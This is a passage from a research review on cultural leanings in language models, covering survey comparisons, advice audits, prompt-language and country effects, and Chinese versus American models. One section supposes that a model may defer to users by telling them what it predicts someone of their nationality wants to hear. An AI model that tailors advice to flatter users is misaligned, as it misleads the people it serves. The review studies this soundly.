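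A model answering in its own words can argue both sides, ask a question or suggest a compromise, all of which a questionnaire would count as a failure to answer. But the judge's own leaning then affects the score. If a reply tells a daughter to talk to her father about what he wants and to look after herself as well, an American judge might well call it balanced, while a judge who thinks a good daughter shouldn't have to ask could call it clearly individualist. Two judges who agree may share a background, and language models used as judges may have the very leaning under study. Having people from several countries grade a sample of the same replies would show how serious this problem is.

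Graded advice usually has no human baseline either. The World Values Survey records what tens of thousands of people think about abortion and God, but no survey of that size records what advice people would give this woman. Graded advice can therefore show that one model stresses duty more than another, or that a model changes its advice when the user mentions Lagos. It can't show that a model advises more like an American than like a Nigerian until someone collects advice on the same problem from Americans and Nigerians.

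Khan and colleagues tested models more indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in an individualist and a collectivist tone, then asked five models to rate 100 pairs. The models' preference between the two tones did not detectably change when they rated the letters side by side instead of one at a time, and it changed slightly with the number of points on the scale. It shifted clearly depending on whether the prompt cast them as hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial, but a hiring manager and a career coach might reasonably want different letters.

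## Do models lean individualist when no country is named?

Models mostly do lean individualist, but the leaning is narrower than the best-known results suggest. When a prompt gives no hint of where the user lives, a chatbot's survey answers usually resemble those of people in rich Western countries, and its advice tends to favour the user's own plans over the family's. But on psychologists' questionnaires that measure individualism itself, the leaning is small, and some models score higher on collectivism.

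### The first comparisons

Early studies mostly measured which countries' answers a model's answers resembled, which is a broader question than whether the model is individualist. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations who took part in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They asked the model each question 1,000 times, to match the approximate size of a country's sample, and kept 262 variables on subjects from corruption to religion. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. It was furthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

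Atari and colleagues also calculated how closely GPT's answers matched the average answers in each nation. The match weakened as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations. It was even more strongly correlated with income per head and the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for each). Rich countries tend to be more individualist, so these correlations can't show whether GPT's answers track wealth or individualism. They also found that GPT was closest to Western groups, but that on some patterns in the data it was an outlier among the human groups.

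Two smaller tasks in the same study come closer to measuring individualism. In the first, GPT chose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Westerners more often pair hair with beard, because both are kinds of hair, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the second task, GPT listed ten ways "an average person" might complete a sentence beginning "I am". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as Westerners do, rather than family ties and social roles, which is close to what psychologists call an independent self-construal. But because the question was about an average person, the answers may reflect a mistaken picture of humanity more than the model's own leaning.

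The same ambiguity affects *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, in which Tao and colleagues told five GPT models to answer as "an average human being" or a near-synonym. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was nearest to Sweden and GPT-4 to Australia. If GPT-4o followed the instruction literally, it estimated that the average human being has values close to those of Finland.

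The five models' results agreed on self-expression but differed on religion and tradition. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were on the secular side, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and the other two were near the world average. When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the procedure, GPT-4o scored close to (3.35, 0.50), which they give as the average for Tao and colleagues' models. The result is therefore repeatable, at least for this family of models and this wording, although self-expression is not the same as individualism.

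Two other studies from 2023 often appear alongside these, but they offer less evidence about the default. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao et al., 2023) used Hofstede's questionnaire. ChatGPT matched American culture closely when the prompt supplied an American context, and adapted less well to other contexts. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) used questions from cross-national surveys to test a model trained with Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles to shape a model's behaviour. The model's default answers were closer to the opinions of some populations than of others. But the survey questions were about global issues, so a close match with a country is weak evidence of whether the model would answer that a daughter should stay with her father.

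### An audit of advice

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested that kind of question directly with ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, the eldest child of ageing parents has a career opportunity abroad. The parents say they will be fine but are visibly struggling, and relatives call staying a duty. In others, a student wants to leave a degree that the parents chose and paid for, a newly married woman's husband expects her to stop working, and an employee believes a manager is making a harmful mistake.

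Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered for users from ten countries under four conditions:

- English, with no country named (30 answers, all counted as American)
- the local language, with no country named (270 answers)
- the local language, with a sentence such as "I am from India" (270 answers)
- English, with the same sentence (270 answers)

Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted an "anchor", a number from 1 to 5 meant to represent local opinion as recorded by the World Values Survey. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than people in that country.

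The average gap was +0.76. By model, it was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), and Japan (−0.43) was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the anchor. By topic, the gap was largest for the married woman's career (+1.85) and an arranged marriage (+1.78). It was −0.26 for the employee with the mistaken manager.

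Most of these answers don't measure a default leaning, because the prompt named the user's country in 540 of the 840 cases and was in a language other than English in another 240. The remaining 60 came from English prompts that named no country. Of these, 30 were American and 30 were counted as Nigerian because the audit treated English as Nigeria's local language.

The country gaps also look different when you separate the advice from the anchors. The averages below are calculated from the scores and anchors that Jeripity Venkata published, and each is rounded separately.

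| Country | Advice score | Survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

India's gap is only the fifth largest, behind those of countries including Russia, China and Brazil. Indian users received by far the most collectivist advice. The advice scores for all other countries lie between 3.7 and 4.2, while the anchors range from 2.1 to 4.1, so the gaps differ mostly because the anchors do.

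### The wrong survey questions

The anchors are probably wrong. Jeripity Venkata describes them as items on authority, gender, divorce, obedience and religion, but in the World Values Survey (2023) list of questions for Wave 7, only the question number given for religion matches the description.

| Audit's description | Number given | What the survey asks under that number |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Q71 | Confidence in the government |
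| Gender | Q75 | Confidence in universities |
| Divorce | Q45 | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| Obedience | Q31 | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Religion | Q6 | How important religion is in life |

The audit's anchors suggest that it used data from the wrong questions, rather than just misprinting the question numbers. The survey's question on divorce, Q185, asks how justifiable it is on a scale from 1 to 10. Converted to a five-point scale, the World Values Survey answers come to about 3.5 for the United States and 3.8 for Germany, but the audit's divorce anchors are 2.10 and 2.35. Its gender anchor makes Germany (2.09) more traditional than Nigeria (2.40), which is hard to believe about married women's careers but quite possible about trust in universities.

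The conversion to a five-point scale is faulty too. Jeripity Venkata reports using the ends of each question's answer scale as 1 and 5. By that method, a country could get exactly 5.00 only if every respondent chose the most extreme answer, yet several countries do, including Japan for divorce. If that anchor really comes from Q45, it should be about 4.6, because only 80.6 percent of Japanese respondents called greater respect for authority a bad thing. The audit most likely stretched the scale so that countries at the extremes got 1 or 5.

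An anchor of 2 would then mean that a country is near the collectivist end of the countries surveyed, whereas a score of 2 from the judges means that a reply sounds fairly collectivist, so the difference between the two numbers is meaningless. Even with the right questions and a correct conversion, survey answers would not be a baseline for advice.

This undermines the average gap of +0.76 and the country gaps, including the reversal for Japan. Jeripity Venkata attributes the reversal to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training text. But Japanese users received about the same advice as Chinese and Mexican users. Japan is unusual because its anchor is half a point above the American one. That anchor depends heavily on scores of 5.00 for religion and "divorce", each used for two dilemmas. Akaliyski and colleagues' index puts Japan and the United States almost level, so a large Japanese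 lead is implausible. The models may still stereotype Japanese users, since naming Japan in an English prompt produced fairly low scores (3.5 on average).

### What is left of the audit

The advice scores don't depend on the anchors. The 60 replies to English prompts with no country named averaged 4.2, well on the individualist side of the scale's midpoint. The judges were told the user's country, which might have influenced the scores. This group allows an unplanned check, because its American and Nigerian prompts were identical. The replies averaged 4.23 when the judges were told the user was American and 4.17 when they were told the user was Nigerian, so the label seems to have made little difference, at least for these two countries.

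The correlation between the two judges' scores was only 0.575, so a single reply's score is unreliable. Averaging over many replies removes much of that noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that both judges share. The audit used no human graders to check for such a bias. The judges also saw only the reply, not the dilemma.

The contrast between marriage and work doesn't depend on the anchors either. Adding the average anchors back to the reported gaps gives advice scores of about 4.3 for the married woman's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, against about 3.1 for the dispute with the manager and 3.2 for the conflict between career and a religious festival. Jeripity Venkata describes the models as deferential on workplace questions. The advice about the manager could also reflect ordinary prudence, since the employee says that objecting openly could seriously damage their career, and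 even a committed individualist might advise them to be careful.

The wording of the dilemmas may have raised the scores on the other topics. The student hates the degree and feels suffocated, the wife doesn't want to give up her career, and a user whose family opposes therapy feels they really need help. A model that supports whatever the user seems to want would look individualist in all three cases. The audit would have needed some reversed dilemmas to separate support for the user from a preference for independence. In one, for example, the eldest child could want to stay with the parents while friends insist on the job abroad. A model that still recommended the job would be favouring independence.

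Comparisons between conditions are also sound if they stay within one country. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the English prompts lowered the average score from 4.17 to 3.78. When prompts named a country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's advice became 0.09 points more individualist, but that could be chance. These language effects are small compared with the distance from the midpoint to the default score of 4.2.

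### Asking about individualism itself

Tang, Zeng and Dong (2025), in *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI*, gave 11 models the 32-item scale that Singelis, Triandis and colleagues published in 1995. Eight items measure each of the four forms, so scores for each form can range from 8 to 40, and a model that always answered "neutral" would score 24 on each form. Tang and colleagues ran the scale ten times per model and reported the scores for each form from the run closest to that model's average. In the table, H and V stand for horizontal and vertical, and I and C for individualism and collectivism. The difference is the sum of the two individualism scores minus the sum of the two collectivism scores. Consistency is the correlation between a model's answers on two occasions.

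| Model | HI | VI | HC | VC | Difference | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9b | 30 | 22 | 20 | 18 | +14 | 0.27 |
| ERNIE 3.5 | 32 | 27 | 25 | 23 | +11 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 28 | 26 | 27 | +7 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 | 29 | 28 | 21 | 29 | +7 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 28 | 25 | 23 | 23 | +7 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33 | 31 | 28 | 30 | +6 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 28 | 27 | 28 | +4 | 0.83 |
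| Mistral-7b | 23 | 17 | 16 | 20 | +4 | 0.93 |
| Vicuna-7b | 28 | 16 | 22 | 24 | −2 | 0.26 |
| Moonshot-v1 | 31 | 27 | 28 | 34 | −4 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 20 | 39 | 29 | −14 | 0.93 |

Eight of the 11 models agreed more with individualist items than with collectivist ones. The average difference was small, though, at under 4 points, or less than a quarter of a point per item on the five-point scale. GLM-4-9b leaned most individualist, but its answers varied widely from one occasion to the next, as did those of two of the three models that leaned collectivist. Some models also agreed more readily than others, whatever the item. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above neutral on all four forms and Mistral-7b below neutral on all four, so comparing scores within a model is safer than comparing them between models.

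The models' limited individualist leaning comes mainly from horizontal individualism, the egalitarian kind, measured by statements such as "I am a unique individual". It was the highest score, or tied for the highest, in nine of the 11 models and averaged 30. Vertical individualism, the competitive kind, includes the statement "Competition is the law of nature" and averaged 24.5, close to neutral. The Dutch survey panel described earlier also scored much higher on horizontal than on vertical individualism. The panel's scores can't be compared directly with the models' scores, because the panel answered a shorter version of the scale with seven options, and Tang and colleagues give no human scores for their version.

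GPT-4o mini's high collectivism score may reflect a friendly manner rather than a sense of duty, so the model may be less of an exception than it appears. It scored 39 out of 40 on horizontal collectivism and gave fairly consistent answers, but it also had the highest horizontal individualism of all 11 models and scored below neutral on competition. That combination fits the "warm fuzzy" profile that Talhelm considers Western.

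Other results on the collectivist side may have the same explanation. In *I Am Not Them* (2024), Gemini, answering in English without a persona, averaged 7.79 on collectivist items and 6.79 on individualist ones. Llama averaged 7.00 on both in English, and scored higher on the collectivist items in French and Korean. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), which is about changing a model's internal features to shift its answers, quotes a reply the model gave before any such change, saying that independence and interdependence are both crucial but interdependence matters more. This is only one reply, and a chatbot might well answer this way when asked to choose between two appealing abstract ideas.

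Evidence from real use would avoid many of these problems. According to Jeripity Venkata, Claude's developer, Anthropic, analysed about 308,000 conversations in 2025 and found that Claude expressed values such as personal autonomy and individual enablement in about 35 percent of them. That description needs checking against Anthropic's own study, because the audit contains mismatched survey questions. Even if the figure is right, it measures how often Claude expresses these values, not how often it puts them ahead of a duty to family when the two conflict. Helping someone write their own code, for example, could count as enablement but be unrelated to collectivism.

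### How strong and how general is the leaning?

The leaning is strongest on questions about personal freedom in private life. Even the Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, advice about marriage and women's careers averaged above 4 out of 5. These tests use different formats and have different faults, so the leaning they share is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

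The individualist lean is much weaker when the question is whether relationships and harmony matter, because models tend to agree that they do. Models can agree with that and still advise a woman to keep her job against her husband's wishes. Many people in Western countries also hold both views. The evidence fits a preference for personal choice combined with general goodwill, so calling the default simply "individualist" would be misleading if the word suggests selfishness.

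The evidence also covers some models and languages much better than others. The early map results all come from GPT models questioned in English. The advice audit adds Claude and Gemini but has only ten dilemmas. When its prompts were in Hindi, the average score fell to 3.15, nearly at the midpoint, even with no country named, so a model's default can depend on the language of the prompt.

Specific duties are the least tested part of models' default leanings. Q38 in the World Values Survey is about whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent, so it fits the eldest child's dilemma far better than a question about business executives. None of the studies above reports models' answers to it separately.

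## Does the leaning change with the language of the prompt or the country named?

Naming a country in the prompt usually shifts a model's answers on individualism in the direction that surveys of people suggest. Changing only the language has a smaller effect, which varies from model to model and is sometimes in the opposite direction to the surveys. Two research teams disagree about whether the language effect is real. Much of their disagreement comes from asking the models different questions and calculating the size of a difference in different ways.

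### The same questions in Chinese and English

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, the same psychological measures in Chinese and in English. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the three researchers used ERNIE 3.5 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4. They ran each measure 100 times per language, resetting the model each time.

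Four of the measures were about whether the self or the group comes first. Three were rating scales with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", which MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* quotes. The fourth used pictures of pairs of circles, ranging from completely separate to almost entirely overlapping, and the model had to choose the pair that best represented a person's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues. When prompted in Chinese, both models gave more collectivist ratings and chose circles that overlapped more.

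Three other measures tested cognitive style. Analytic thinking concentrates on individual objects and formal rules, while holistic thinking pays more attention to context. In Chinese, the models were more likely to explain people's behaviour by their circumstances rather than their personality. They were also more likely to reject a valid argument with an absurd conclusion (cigarettes are made of plants, everything made of plants is healthy, so cigarettes are healthy). And they gave higher odds to surprising changes, such as two children who fight in kindergarten becoming lovers as adults. Psychologists report similar differences between East Asians and Westerners, but these tasks are only indirectly related to individualism, since someone can explain behaviour by circumstances and still put their own career before their parents.

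Lu and colleagues also asked GPT to advise an insurance company on which of two slogans to use, "Your future, your peace of mind" or "Your family's future, your promise". GPT leaned toward the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the individual one when asked in English. Asking for advice is closer to how people use chatbots than a rating scale is, but the answers may not reveal a leaning. A company that asks in Chinese probably has Chinese customers, and GPT may have recommended the slogan it predicted would sell.

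Two of the researchers, Zhang and Lu, told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". They attribute the differences to patterns in the training text and don't claim that a model has a culture in the way a person does.

### An attempt to repeat the result

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. Lu and colleagues had used 4 to 12 items per task and, according to Sun and Wang, hadn't released the items or prompts. So Sun and Wang wrote their own, with 30 to 60 items for each of four tasks, and added a small version of the circles task.

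Switching the prompt's language made no statistically detectable difference to the eight models' average answers on any of the four main tasks. When models rated the likely future of a relationship on a seven-point scale, for example, their average answers in Chinese and English differed by only 0.004 points. That difference is so small partly because individual models shifted in opposite directions. GPT's ratings were 0.23 points higher in Chinese, and Kimi K2's were 0.30 points lower. On the circles task, only ERNIE chose differently in the two languages.

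*Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined Sun and Wang's comment. The editors replied that the comment did not "fundamentally challenge or criticize" the study's conclusions to the extent they looked for. Sun and Wang then released the comment themselves.

They are right that a handful of items is too few. Asking the same four questions 100 times shows how consistently a model answers them, but not whether it would answer four others the same way. Their own experiments, though, differ from the original in ways that could have hidden a language effect.

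The replacement for the three collectivism scales doesn't appear to measure collectivism. The example item asks how likely the relationship between two people in conflict is to improve. Half the items add a reminder that people grow and change, which raised the answers by 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1, while language changed them by only 0.005. This shows that models respond to a hint about change, but it gives little evidence about whether they would agree more in Chinese that people should stick with their group.

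The attribution task has a different problem, because Sun and Wang told models in both languages to answer as an "average Chinese person." Lu and colleagues had found that telling GPT in English that it was an average person born and living in China made its answers resemble those it gave in Chinese. Their theory therefore predicts little difference between languages on Sun and Wang's version of the task.

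The instructions may also have suppressed differences. In their example prompt, Sun and Wang tell the model not to assume anything about unstated details such as cultural background, to choose the neutral rating if the scenario doesn't give enough information, and to give a short reason based on its details. A model that follows these instructions closely should answer in much the same way in any language.

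The two studies may disagree because Sun and Wang tested newer models, which developers may have made more consistent across languages. Temperature probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sun and Wang list both studies as setting it to zero, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable.

### Can one difference be both negligible and large?

Both teams report standardised effect sizes, but they may have standardised them differently. The usual measure, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. For a model, that could be the spread across different questions or across repeated runs of the same questions. Repeated runs usually vary much less, so dividing by their spread makes the same difference look larger.

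In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a workplace story about someone who keeps arriving late, and asked them to rate ten possible reasons from 1 to 7. They repeated this 100 times each in Chinese and English. ERNIE's average rating for explanations based on the individual was 4.66 in Chinese and 4.84 in English. The 0.18-point difference gives an effect size (d) of about 0.7, calculated from their reported test statistic, which psychologists would call medium to large.

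Sun and Wang found that the same version of ERNIE also scored 0.175 points lower in Chinese on their attribution task. They divided this difference by the spread across items, got a d of 0.17 and called the effect negligible. The two tasks don't measure quite the same thing, so the nearly identical differences are partly a coincidence. Still, "medium to large" and "negligible" can describe shifts of the same size in a model's answers. If Lu and colleagues standardised by the spread across their 100 runs, as seems likely, their description doesn't show that a user would notice the difference.

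Averages across models can also mislead. Hu and colleagues used a pairing task like the one Atari and colleagues gave GPT, with sets such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, which shows a preference for relationships over categories. With the two models' scores combined, the preference for relationships was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, and Hu and colleagues conclude that changing the language did not trigger the expected way of thinking.

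But ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the human pattern. The combined averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, a substantial shift in the human direction. GPT-4o's shift here fits what Lu and colleagues reported for GPT, although its explanations of lateness barely changed.

Hu and colleagues call such irregular patterns "machine culture", meaning something that reflects neither the developer's culture nor the user's. The evidence for irregularity is good. When describing a scene, the models mentioned more objects in English (10.9 on average) than in Chinese (10.1), although East Asians usually describe more of the background than Americans do. But two models may respond differently to Chinese just because they learned from different text or had different post-training, so explaining the difference doesn't require a new kind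 of culture.

Some of the irregularity looks like the response styles that distort surveys of people. When Hu and colleagues asked how often the models would ideally like to feel various emotions, English prompts raised the ratings for both excited and calm emotions. In English, ERNIE gave calm emotions the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. The same problem could affect Lu and colleagues' rating scales, but their circle and slogan tasks are less vulnerable because they require a choice.

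### Language against country

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn compared the effect of changing the prompt's language with that of naming a nationality, using 11 languages, each paired with a country. One prompt, in the local language, asked the model to reply as "a human". A second, also in the local language, named a nationality, for example by asking for the perspective of a Brazilian person. A third named the nationality in English.

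Their results for Hofstede's individualism index show how much the two methods differ. The table gives each country's distance below the United States, calculated from the average scores of their ten models and converted back to index points. Taking differences cancels the unpublished constant. Because the original averages are rounded, each model figure could be off by about three points.

| Country | Models, local language only | Models, English with nationality named | People, published scores |
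|---|---|---|---|
| China | 31 | 81 | 71 |
| Turkey | 20 | 59 | 54 |
| Arab countries | 22 | 62 | 53 |
| Brazil | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Russia | 3 | 62 | 52 |
| Iran | 28 | 48 | 50 |
| Japan | 25 | 76 | 45 |
| India | 3 | 64 | 43 |
| Germany | 3 | 22 | 24 |
| Netherlands | −8 | −14 | 11 |

Changing only the language of the prompt moved the models' answers in the expected direction for most countries, but not far. Prompts in Chinese produced less than half of the published gap between China and the United States, and prompts in Hindi and Russian produced almost none of the gaps for India and Russia. Naming the nationality produced much larger gaps, which were close to the published ones for Iran, Turkey and Germany, but far too large for Japan and too small for Brazil. The models' answers were more individualist for the Dutch than for Americans, whereas the published Dutch score is slightly lower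 than the American one.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also calculated how closely each model's index scores followed the published scores across the 11 countries. The average correlation was 0.36 when the prompt was in the local language and named no nationality, 0.59 when it was in the local language and named the nationality, and 0.78 when it was in English and named the nationality. When the prompt named the nationality, the match was therefore worse in the local language than in English.

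The average for language alone hides large differences between models. GPT-4o reached 0.79 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.74, while Mistral's and Qwen's correlations were slightly negative. With only 11 countries, a single correlation below about 0.6 could easily be chance. Even so, a researcher who tested only GPT-4o would probably conclude that language matters a great deal, and one who tested only Qwen that it matters little, so it is less surprising that studies of different models disagree.

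On the World Values Survey questions, changing the language made answers vary between countries about as much as naming the nationality did, but much of this variation had little to do with how people in those countries differ. Some of it may come from translation. One question asks about "having casual sex" in English, intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships in German, and sex outside a formal or marital relationship in Arabic. A model that answers the Arabic version more strictly may be applying the same standard to a different question.

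### What a country cue does

A language model's answer depends on all the text in its prompt, so even one sentence about a country can change which answers are likely. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues told each GPT model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country, a method known as cultural prompting. According to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, this worked better on GPT models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, but it sometimes moved the answers further from the country's. The wording matters too. Khan and colleagues' optimised prompt, described earlier, removed much of the distance between models and countries without any retraining.

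Naming a country in the prompt can shift a model's answers in the right direction and still leave them much closer to another country's. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked models in English to reply as an Indian person, the models gave more collectivist answers to Hofstede's four questions. But their answers to 23 World Values Survey questions correlated only 0.20 with those of actual Indians, compared with 0.72 with Americans' answers and 0.67 with Germans'.

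The kind of request matters as well. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests this with 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic with Jordan and English with Kenya. The researchers first measured how far each model's answer to a plain English survey question was from the answers of people in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then changed the prompt and measured again:

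improvement = distance before − distance after

A negative result means the change made the match worse. Before the change, most distances were between 0.31 and 0.37. In the table, Kenya stands for whichever country the prompt named, and the researchers wrote each prompt in the language of the pair.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
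| "I am from Kenya." | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Kenya." | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language of the prompt made three of the four models match people's answers slightly less well. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. Even the best results were modest. Asking GPT-5.4 for predictions reduced its distance from people's answers by about a fifth. Gemini did marginally better, but it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the questions when asked to predict.

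The results from the prediction prompts may understate how well the models can predict other people's views. Every prompt asked for someone else's view but ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option that "best matches your view". The questions also cover far more than individualism. The models improved most on religion and did poorly on trust in institutions.

### Knowledge, stereotype or deference?

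Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad while her father needs help at home, and the model's advice becomes more collectivist when she mentions that she is Indian. The model may be using knowledge of how Indian families usually handle such decisions and what care is available in India. It may be relying on a stereotype that Indians always put family first. Or it may be deferring to her by saying what it predicts an Indian wants to hear. All three would produce the same shift in a test score, and a model could combine them.

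GPT-5.4's predictions above broadly reproduced the order of countries on religion, with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. This suggests some knowledge of the countries, but these contrasts are well known, and someone with only general knowledge could get most of them right.

Smaller or less familiar differences are a better test, and the models often get them wrong. Qwen's predictions for the United States, Canada and Great Britain were further from people's answers than its answers to the plain English prompts were. GPT-5.4 predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they are less optimistic. It also failed to predict China's unusually high trust in institutions.

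The models' answers for Japan are the clearest sign of a stereotype about individualism. When the prompt names the nationality in English, the answers put Japan 76 index points below the United States and almost level with China. The published gap between Japan and the United States is 45 points, and Akaliyski and colleagues' newer index shows almost no gap.

The models also seem to blur neighbouring societies together. When asked in English to reply as an Arab person, they gave answers that correlated more with Iranians' (0.67) and Turks' (0.62) than with Egyptians' (0.48). The comparison is imperfect because the survey didn't ask Egyptians four of the questions on sexual morality. Stereotypes sometimes appeared in the replies themselves, as when Llama, playing a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

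Role-play may exaggerate a leaning further. In *I Am Not Them*, researchers gave ChatGPT an individualist persona in English, French and German, and it rejected collectivist values more strongly than it endorsed individualist ones. A collectivist persona in Chinese, Japanese and Korean produced a similar pattern. People can value both, as the Dutch survey panel described earlier did.

Deference is harder to identify. "I am from Kenya" doesn't ask the model to change its answer, so any change beyond the effect of language might be deference. On the survey questions, this change was small for GPT-5.4, which came much closer to people's answers when asked to predict them. This suggests that the model had relevant knowledge but mostly didn't apply it when the user only mentioned a country. Advice may be different, since mentioning Nigeria made it noticeably more collectivist in Jeripity Venkata's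 audit. But good advice might also differ between Nigeria and Germany for practical reasons, such as what care a family can buy.

Researchers could test whether a model is applying what it knows about a country or deferring to the user by varying the user's nationality separately from that of the person with the dilemma. An Indian user could ask about a German friend whose father needs help in Germany, and a German user could ask the same about an Indian friend in India. The advice should follow the friend's country if the model is applying its knowledge, and the user's country if it is deferring. The studies described here didn't make this comparison.

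To separate knowledge from a stereotype, researchers could add details that contradict the stereotype. The Indian daughter might say that her father is urging her to go and that her brother lives next door. A model that still tells her to stay because family comes first in India would be relying on the stereotype and ignoring what she said. On surveys, researchers could ask the model to predict the full spread of answers within a country, or the difference between graduates in Delhi and farmers in Bihar. A model with only a national stereotype would probably predict too little disagreement among Indians, even if it got their average right.

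## Do models built in different countries lean differently?

Models built in different countries sometimes lean differently, but a developer's home country doesn't reliably predict how its model will answer. Some researchers report that American models are individualist and Chinese ones collectivist, while others find Chinese models at least as individualist as American ones. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tests' questions.

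### Reports of a difference

*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap, between GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Its 200 prompts, half about individualism and half about hierarchy, were a mix of dilemmas, requests to judge a person's behaviour, and sentences to complete. On a scale from −2 (collectivist) to +2 (individualist), GPT-4 averaged 1.21 and ERNIE −0.89.

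In one dilemma, a software engineer called Meiling has the chance to lead a project that could make her career, but her team is struggling to meet a deadline and her manager asks for help. GPT-4 advised her to keep most of her time for her own project. ERNIE told her to help the team, because "the success of the collective is more important than any individual's ambition".

A gap of 2.1 points is large on a scale only four points wide, but the study should have been more careful, and somebody should repeat it before anyone relies on the result. Fenech-Borg and colleagues asked each question once. They don't say whether ERNIE received the prompts in Chinese or English, and their description of the method names the Chinese model only by example, as ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. One of the two works they cite for Hofstede's dimensions is a paper about locating events in videos.

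*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested four American models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) and four Chinese ones (ERNIE 3.5, ERNIE 4.0, GLM-4 and Qwen-14b). It used GLOBE, a framework that scores two kinds of collectivism from 1 to 7 and is based on a survey of 17,370 people in 62 societies. In-group collectivism is pride in and loyalty to one's family or organisation. Institutional collectivism is how much institutions reward sharing and collective action.

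Each model first answered GLOBE's 75 survey items while role-playing 489 combinations of job, company and industry. It then wrote short answers to 900 open questions, and other language models scored the answers.

| | In-group collectivism | Institutional collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| People in China | 5.09 | 4.56 |
| People in the United States | 5.77 | 4.17 |
| Chinese models, questionnaire | 4.65 | 5.08 |
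| American models, questionnaire | 3.28 | 3.83 |
| Chinese models, open writing | 5.10 | 4.84 |
| American models, open writing | 4.51 | 4.59 |

The questionnaire gaps are large, but the Chinese models scored higher on all nine of GLOBE's dimensions, including gender equality and assertiveness. This probably reflects a tendency to pick higher numbers, which is why Karinshak and colleagues distrust the scores. Some items also seem unsuitable. For example, one is about whether "this organization" stresses orderliness and consistency, so the model's answer describes an imaginary company and needn't reflect the model's own leanings.

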